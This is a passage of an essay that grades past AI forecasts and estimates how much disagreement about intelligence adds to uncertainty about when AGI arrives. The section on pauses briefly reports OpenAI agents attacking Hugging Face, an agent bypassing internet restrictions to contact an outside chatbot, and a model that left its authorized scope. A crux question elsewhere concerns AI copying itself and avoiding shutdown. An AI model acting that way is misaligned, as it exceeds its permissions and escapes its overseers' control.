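*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario.

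The 65% depends heavily on how they counted. They averaged over categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about compute, which they didn't want to dominate the result. Progress on METR's time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their model, but only 66% as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error. They also found less evidence than before that AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. One of them wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that this lower starting point, more than slow growth since then, explained their poor score on that measure.

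*AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score its forecasters accepted was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, which is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* lists the same model at 80%, more than three-fifths of the gain, probably because the model made several attempts and the best was chosen. A forecast of a test score therefore has to specify the rules for running the test.

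The writers think most of their descriptive predictions are on track, though they admit that some passages described things that were already true. One clear miss was the top AI company's lead, which they expected to be three to nine months and now estimate at zero to two months.

Kokotajlo also wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. The exceptions included the timing of two events. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which largely did not happen. The assessment is a friendly one, since Alexander writes the blog and co-wrote *AI 2027*.

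Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI could arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one wrong, two unresolved and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade.

### Dated claims by individuals

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Networks have become good at finding many abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also choose which scans to take, interpret unusual cases and advise other doctors. Hinton overestimated how much of the job was recognizing patterns.

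Jessica Taylor collects predictions about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* and finds that most overestimated AI progress. She points out that her list has a selection effect, because people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress.

- In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor grades this mostly false. He later said digital superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, failing that, certainly in 2026.
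- In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor grades this false too. Even at Anthropic, the share of merged code that Claude wrote was "over 80%" in May 2026, by the company's own count.
- Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems in 2025. None did, but at least he stated a probability, so his claim has a Brier score of 0.36.

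Skeptics have had a mixed record. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single AI system would complete more than four of a list of ten tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor predicted in 2023 that AI in 2025 would still fail at a kind of word puzzle that people find easy, such as writing exactly twenty words with certain repetitions. She grades that prediction false and says she underestimated reasoning models.

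Some predictions made in 2025 about 2026 can also be checked now. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours supports his prediction, at least at a 50% success rate. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it very likely that a one-gigawatt data center would be fully operational by then, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest at about 0.95 gigawatts in September.

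### Horizon, target and forecaster

Forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025 became more accurate as the deadline approached. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* records that, well before the deadline, two prominent writers on AI risk gave different odds, with Paul Christiano at less than 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 16%. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof solved four of the contest's six problems. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* reports that before the 2025 contest, general-purpose language models could solve two of six problems in a similar American contest. On July 12, 2025, Manifold still gave an AI only a 45% chance of gold. AI companies announced gold-level results about a week later.

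*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed 69 questions and found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. The subject of the forecast mattered more than the time horizon. People underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The computing power result may mean little for AI, because some of the questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

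Forecasts of social effects have been both too low and too high. In the 2025 survey, respondents underestimated company revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern about technology threefold. Company revenue can rise quickly when existing customers pay for more computation, whereas replacing radiologists would require hospitals to reorganize.

It is hard to identify a kind of forecaster who is always best. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave much higher probabilities to AI's successes than superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its forecasting test, ForecastBench. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, replies that many of the questions come with a market price, and that none of the 527 people and systems on the leaderboard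 demonstrably beats that price. An AI system could therefore score well by copying the market's forecast.

### Three explanations for the underestimates

One possible explanation is that forecasters had the wrong theory of intelligence and thought language models lacked something the benchmarks required. If so, people who expected HLMI soon should have made better benchmark forecasts. In the 2025 survey, those who expected it by 2030 did slightly worse than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This is a weak test because few respondents shared LeCun's or Marcus's doubts about scaling, given that 90% expected HLMI by 2040.

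A theory of intelligence doesn't determine a benchmark forecast. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. Someone with that view can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly if they think the scores measure little of what AGI requires. Similarly, LeCun could have predicted the Olympiad gold medal without changing his mind about world models.

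There is better evidence that forecasters gave trends too little weight. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. After three years, spending would be at most 1.4 times as high at the superforecasters' rates, but 2.4 to 7 times as high at Epoch's.

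But following trends would not have prevented every miss. In 2021 MATH was new and the few scores were very low, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend. The jump to 50.3% came partly from better ways of using a language model, such as having it write out its steps. Forecasters could have allowed for such improvements, without knowing what they would be, by looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks.

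The benchmarks may also have been easier than they looked. Competition mathematics is hard for people, but a machine may score well on it without great general ability. Companies also train their models for well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that a model can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly.

This explanation fits the Metaculus tournament, where scores rose faster than people expected and most other measures didn't. It fits the 2025 revenue figures less well. Customers paid almost twice as much as forecasters had predicted, so models were improving at something people valued, though possibly only at a few tasks such as programming. The Olympiad also doesn't look like an easy test in hindsight. Its problems are new every year, so companies can't train models on them in advance, although they can use thousands of similar ones.

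To separate the explanations, researchers could ask forecasters whether they think language models lack something essential, then show a random half of them past scores on comparable benchmarks. If seeing the scores removed most of the error among both skeptics and optimists, the main problem would be that forecasters had neglected past trends. Researchers could also write a new version of each benchmark after the models had finished training, to see how much of the improvement came from preparation for the test.

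### What good benchmark forecasts don't show

A forecaster predicting a benchmark score usually knows the test, the current score and the maximum, whereas experts disagree about what would even count as a test for AGI. The best systems in the 2025 survey scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, above the human baseline of 1, but the benchmark consists of tidy, self-contained tasks that give quick feedback. Epoch AI warns that a high score doesn't mean AI can do the whole job of a researcher, who works with millions of lines of code and many unfinished projects. Respondents who predicted the score correctly could therefore still be wrong about when AI will automate research.

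Good short-term forecasters also disagree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. Readers therefore can't use these scores to choose between optimists and pessimists about AI's long-term risks.

A few forecasts about very advanced AI can be checked soon. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines this prediction more precisely and gives it about a 6% chance.

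Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Since both groups considered it very unlikely, the result would be only weak evidence of which group understood AGI better unless Bostrom does say so.

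## How much the dispute about intelligence adds to ten-year uncertainty

People who share a theory of intelligence can give different dates for AGI, some of them similar to the dates given by people with the opposite theory. The dispute makes a ten-year forecast more uncertain only to the extent that the forecast depends on which theory is right.

### AGI dates from each side

The two sides usually sound far apart. LeCun has called Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

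Their dates are closer than that. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives his definition. Three writers of the *AI 2027* scenario gave their dates in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), which they wrote with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two prominent skeptics who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did.

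| Forecaster | View | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | Learning plus computing power is enough | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can use a computer as people do | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Some abilities are still missing | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, November 2025 | AI will speed up once it automates AI research | "Strong AGI": does virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
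| Kapoor and Narayanan, November 2025 | AGI can't come from the laboratory alone | Strong AGI | Not soon; people will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Yann LeCun, October 2024 | Language models lack a world model | Human-level AI | Several years if not a decade, perhaps much longer |

LeCun gave his estimate in a 2024 post on X. A decade from then is 2034, which is within the range of the *AI 2027* writers' medians, although he rejects the method they expect to work.

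Hassabis agrees with critics such as Sutton and Marcus on some points. In April 2026 he said that today's models still lack continual learning, good memory and consistent reasoning. Yet his date is among the earliest in the table, because he expects researchers to solve these problems soon. A forecaster's date therefore depends both on whether they think anything is missing and on how hard they think it will be to build. This is consistent with Müller and Bostrom, who found no link between the research approaches people favored and the dates they gave.

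Hassabis's forecast has also moved quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and ten months later he said two to three. Inc. Russia reports that his DeepMind colleague Shane Legg, who co-invented the universal intelligence formula, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, while mathematicians were checking a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic researcher working with Claude. Neither man seems to have changed his theory of intelligence. Hassabis has also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his forecast should be treated with some caution.

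His definition is also vague about the highest level of ability it requires. One test he proposes, which hardly any human would pass, is to train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The *AI 2027* writers and the two skeptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, all think that AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* writers only barely agree about AGI. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They disagree about the 2030s. Kapoor and Narayanan think AGI would have to learn from long use in the real world,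 which limits its speed, while the others expect automated research to get around most such limits.

The *AI 2027* group's median dates are a year old and may now be too late. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), describes a new round of forecasts with shorter timelines, including one from the AI Futures Project, where the three writers work.

Company leaders' dates are probably somewhat too early. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that what they predicted would happen in six months mostly took six to 18 months, while nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. That factor comes from short forecasts and may not apply to longer ones, but the resulting range includes every median in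 the table.

### An invented example with three views

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI will pass some agreed test for AGI by the end of 2036. The forecaster takes three views seriously and weights each by the probability that it is right. All the numbers are invented.

| View | Weight | Chance of passing by 2036 if the view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 0.40 | 85% |
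| One important idea is missing | 0.35 | 40% |
| Several important ideas are missing | 0.25 | 10% |

The pooled forecast is the weighted average, 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.505, or 50.5%.

The expected Brier score measures how uncertain this forecast is. For an event with probability p, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is also the variance of the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. For the pooled forecast it is 0.505 × 0.495 = 0.250, about as uncertain as a coin toss.

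Suppose the forecaster learns which view is right, but not whether AI will pass. The forecast will then be 85%, 40% or 10%, depending on the view, with expected scores of 0.1275, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. The average of these scores, weighted by how likely each view is to be right, is 0.158.

The difference between 0.250 and 0.158 comes from the dispute. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the uncertainty in the same way:

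Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | V)] + Var(E[Y | V])

0.250 = 0.158 + 0.092

- Y is the outcome, 1 or 0, and V is the view that turns out to be right.
- E[Var(Y | V)] is the average uncertainty that remains once the forecaster knows the right view.
- Var(E[Y | V]) measures how widely the three views' forecasts are spread around the pooled one. It is 0.40 × (0.85 − 0.505)² + 0.35 × (0.40 − 0.505)² + 0.25 × (0.10 − 0.505)² = 0.092.

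The dispute accounts for 0.092 of the 0.250, or about 37%. The other 63% would remain even if everyone agreed about intelligence.

That share depends heavily on the inputs. If the three views gave 60%, 50% and 40%, the dispute would account for under 3%. Hassabis's position suggests that the real views overlap more than the invented ones, since someone who thinks several things are missing can still expect AGI by 2029. The weights matter too. For a forecaster who put 90% on the scaling view and 5% on each of the others, the dispute would account for 21%. The dispute adds little to the uncertainty of Amodei or LeCun, who are each fairly sure of their own view, and adds most for someone who can't tell which of them is right.

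The example also assumes that one of the three views is correct. If the correct view is one nobody has proposed, the oracle cannot answer.

### Different targets, different shares

The same three views, with the same weights, can agree on one question and differ completely on another. These numbers are invented too.

| Event | Scaling is enough | One idea missing | Several missing | Pooled | Share due to the dispute |
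|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, a training run uses five times the compute of 2026's largest | 90% | 88% | 85% | 88% | 0.4% |
| AI passes the AGI test by the end of 2028 | 15% | 8% | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| AI passes the AGI test by the end of 2036 | 85% | 40% | 10% | 50.5% | 37% |
| If AI passes by 2036, the system is mainly a scaled-up language model | 95% | 30% | 5% | 50% | 58% |

LeCun can expect companies to buy more processors without believing in scaling himself, as long as he thinks Amodei and Brockman believe in it. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value, because those trends follow from the economics of hardware. But everyone can agree and still be wrong, as participants in the 2022 tournament were when they greatly underestimated spending on training.

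Views differ far more on which method will work. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, LeCun said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from language models (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Brockman expects text models to reach AGI. Knowing which of them was right about intelligence would resolve most of the uncertainty about method, although they could still disagree about who was right if hybrid systems succeeded.

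*Что будет после AGI* (2026) covers an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind. Genewein estimates that effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade, but he gives no comparable estimate for methods. He writes that researchers disagree on whether extending existing designs will be enough for continual learning and world models or whether AI needs new designs.

The deadline matters for the same reason. In the invented example, a pass by 2028 is unlikely under all three views, just as the *AI 2027* writers and the skeptics agreed about the years before 2029. The views may converge again at very distant deadlines, because AGI is expected by then under all of them. The dispute matters most at deadlines in between, when one side expects AGI to have arrived and the other expects it to be decades away.

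### Searching for a question that would change minds

No one can tell forecasters which view of intelligence is right, so they have to rely on questions that will be answered sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how much such questions might help in a related dispute, over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Its definition of catastrophe included human extinction and a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

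*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

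The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could describe the other's best arguments well.

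The participants and organizers also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was by 2030 and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe. The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

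The median skeptic gave this finding only a 1% chance, and would raise their probability of catastrophe to 1% if it happened. The median worried participant would stay at 25% if it happened and drop only to about 23% if it didn't. Skeptics can't expect to change their forecasts much in any case. Someone who now says 0.1% should expect their later forecasts to average 0.1%, so there is at most a 10% chance that they will ever say more than 1%.

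The groups disagreed less about what AI would soon be able to do. On a question about AI writing code by 2030, the worried group gave a median of 65% and the skeptics 70%. On one about AI solving new mathematical problems, the worried group gave 10% and the skeptics 20%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

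Risk is a different question from timing, because someone can expect AGI in 2030 and still think the danger is tiny. Much of this disagreement was about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Timing also played a part, since the worried group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the skeptics by 2450. But the 5% doesn't measure how much a good question would narrow disagreement about AGI dates, and nobody has run the same experiment on those.

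A good question about methods would also remove much less uncertainty than an oracle. Suppose that in 2028 researchers give AI a test of learning on the job, and that the chance of success is 80% if scaling is enough, 50% if one idea is missing and 20% if several are. If AI succeeds, the forecaster from the invented example should raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 50.5% to 64%, and if it fails, lower it to 35%. The expected Brier score falls from 0.250 to 0.229, a reduction of 8% instead of the oracle's 37%. (This assumes that the test tells the forecaster nothing except which view is more likely to be right.)

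### Pauses and government decisions

Even if LeCun and Amodei agreed about everything in computer science, neither could predict exactly when AGI would arrive, because people can decide to slow its development.

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it said it would pause further training of its most capable models, a decision that Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* links to an agent that had bypassed a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in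 internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A forecaster who had known exactly how capable that model would be could still have been wrong about its release date.

Short pauses hardly affect a ten-year forecast. A company that stops for two weeks may reach AGI two weeks later, or its rivals may get there first. But if governments enforced a worldwide five-year halt from 2028, an event otherwise due in 2033 would slip to 2038, past a 2036 deadline. Mowshowitz says more generally that timelines get longer if laboratories or governments limit the pace of development.

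Government policy is hard to predict from what governments say. In September 2026 President Trump signed an agreement with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits. According to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, he also promised never to stifle the industry. The agreement is voluntary, so a forecaster can infer little from it about what the government would do after a serious accident. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which would show how the expected date changes under different policies. A forecaster can then estimate how a halt would change the date without guessing whether one will happen.

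### Chips and power

Supply shortages could also slow AI down, whichever view is right. Genewein lists physical infrastructure among the limits on scaling, and companies have to order data centers and their electricity years before they know how much they will need. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could cut off most of that supply. In the 2023 experiment, the worried group gave an 11.5% chance that major powers would declare war on each other by 2030, and the skeptics gave 2%.

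The effect of a chip shortage would depend partly on who is right about methods. A shortage would hurt a laboratory that needs 100,000 processors for a training run much more than one that can train its world model on a single processor, as LeCun can with his smallest. If AGI turns out to need little computing power, chip supply and policies that restrict it will matter less.

### How much better forecasters could get

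Better forecasting might remove some of the remaining uncertainty, and AI systems are now about as good as the best people on short-term questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports that people took the first two places in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament and an AI system came third. Metaculus users gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer tournament and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030.

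Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think these events involve a lot of chance, and that people are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander disagrees with about 70% confidence. He makes rough estimates from earlier improvements, including the step from simple statistics to prediction markets and the growing lead of chess programs over people. These suggest that if a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI forecaster would on average have given it between 54% and 62%.

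In the three-view example, the pooled forecast gives the actual outcome an average probability of 50%. Knowing the right view would raise that to 68.5%. On these numbers, a correct theory of intelligence would help a forecaster of AGI more than Alexander's best AI forecaster would help a market. The comparison is loose, since the numbers in the example are invented and Alexander's mostly concern geopolitics.

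Alexander suspects that AI itself may be unusually predictable. He argues that someone who fully understood AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. But that person would also have to predict what governments will allow, which depends partly on elections and wars, and Kapoor and Narayanan consider those close to unpredictable.

AI forecasting systems also have little record on questions like these. Alexander asked two of them how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data center activity, and they gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. He wants such a treaty and didn't accept the estimates, because forecasters have mostly proved accurate on ordinary events within a year or two. He admits that he was rejecting the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.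 The agreement between the two systems adds little evidence, because they probably drew on many of the same web pages.
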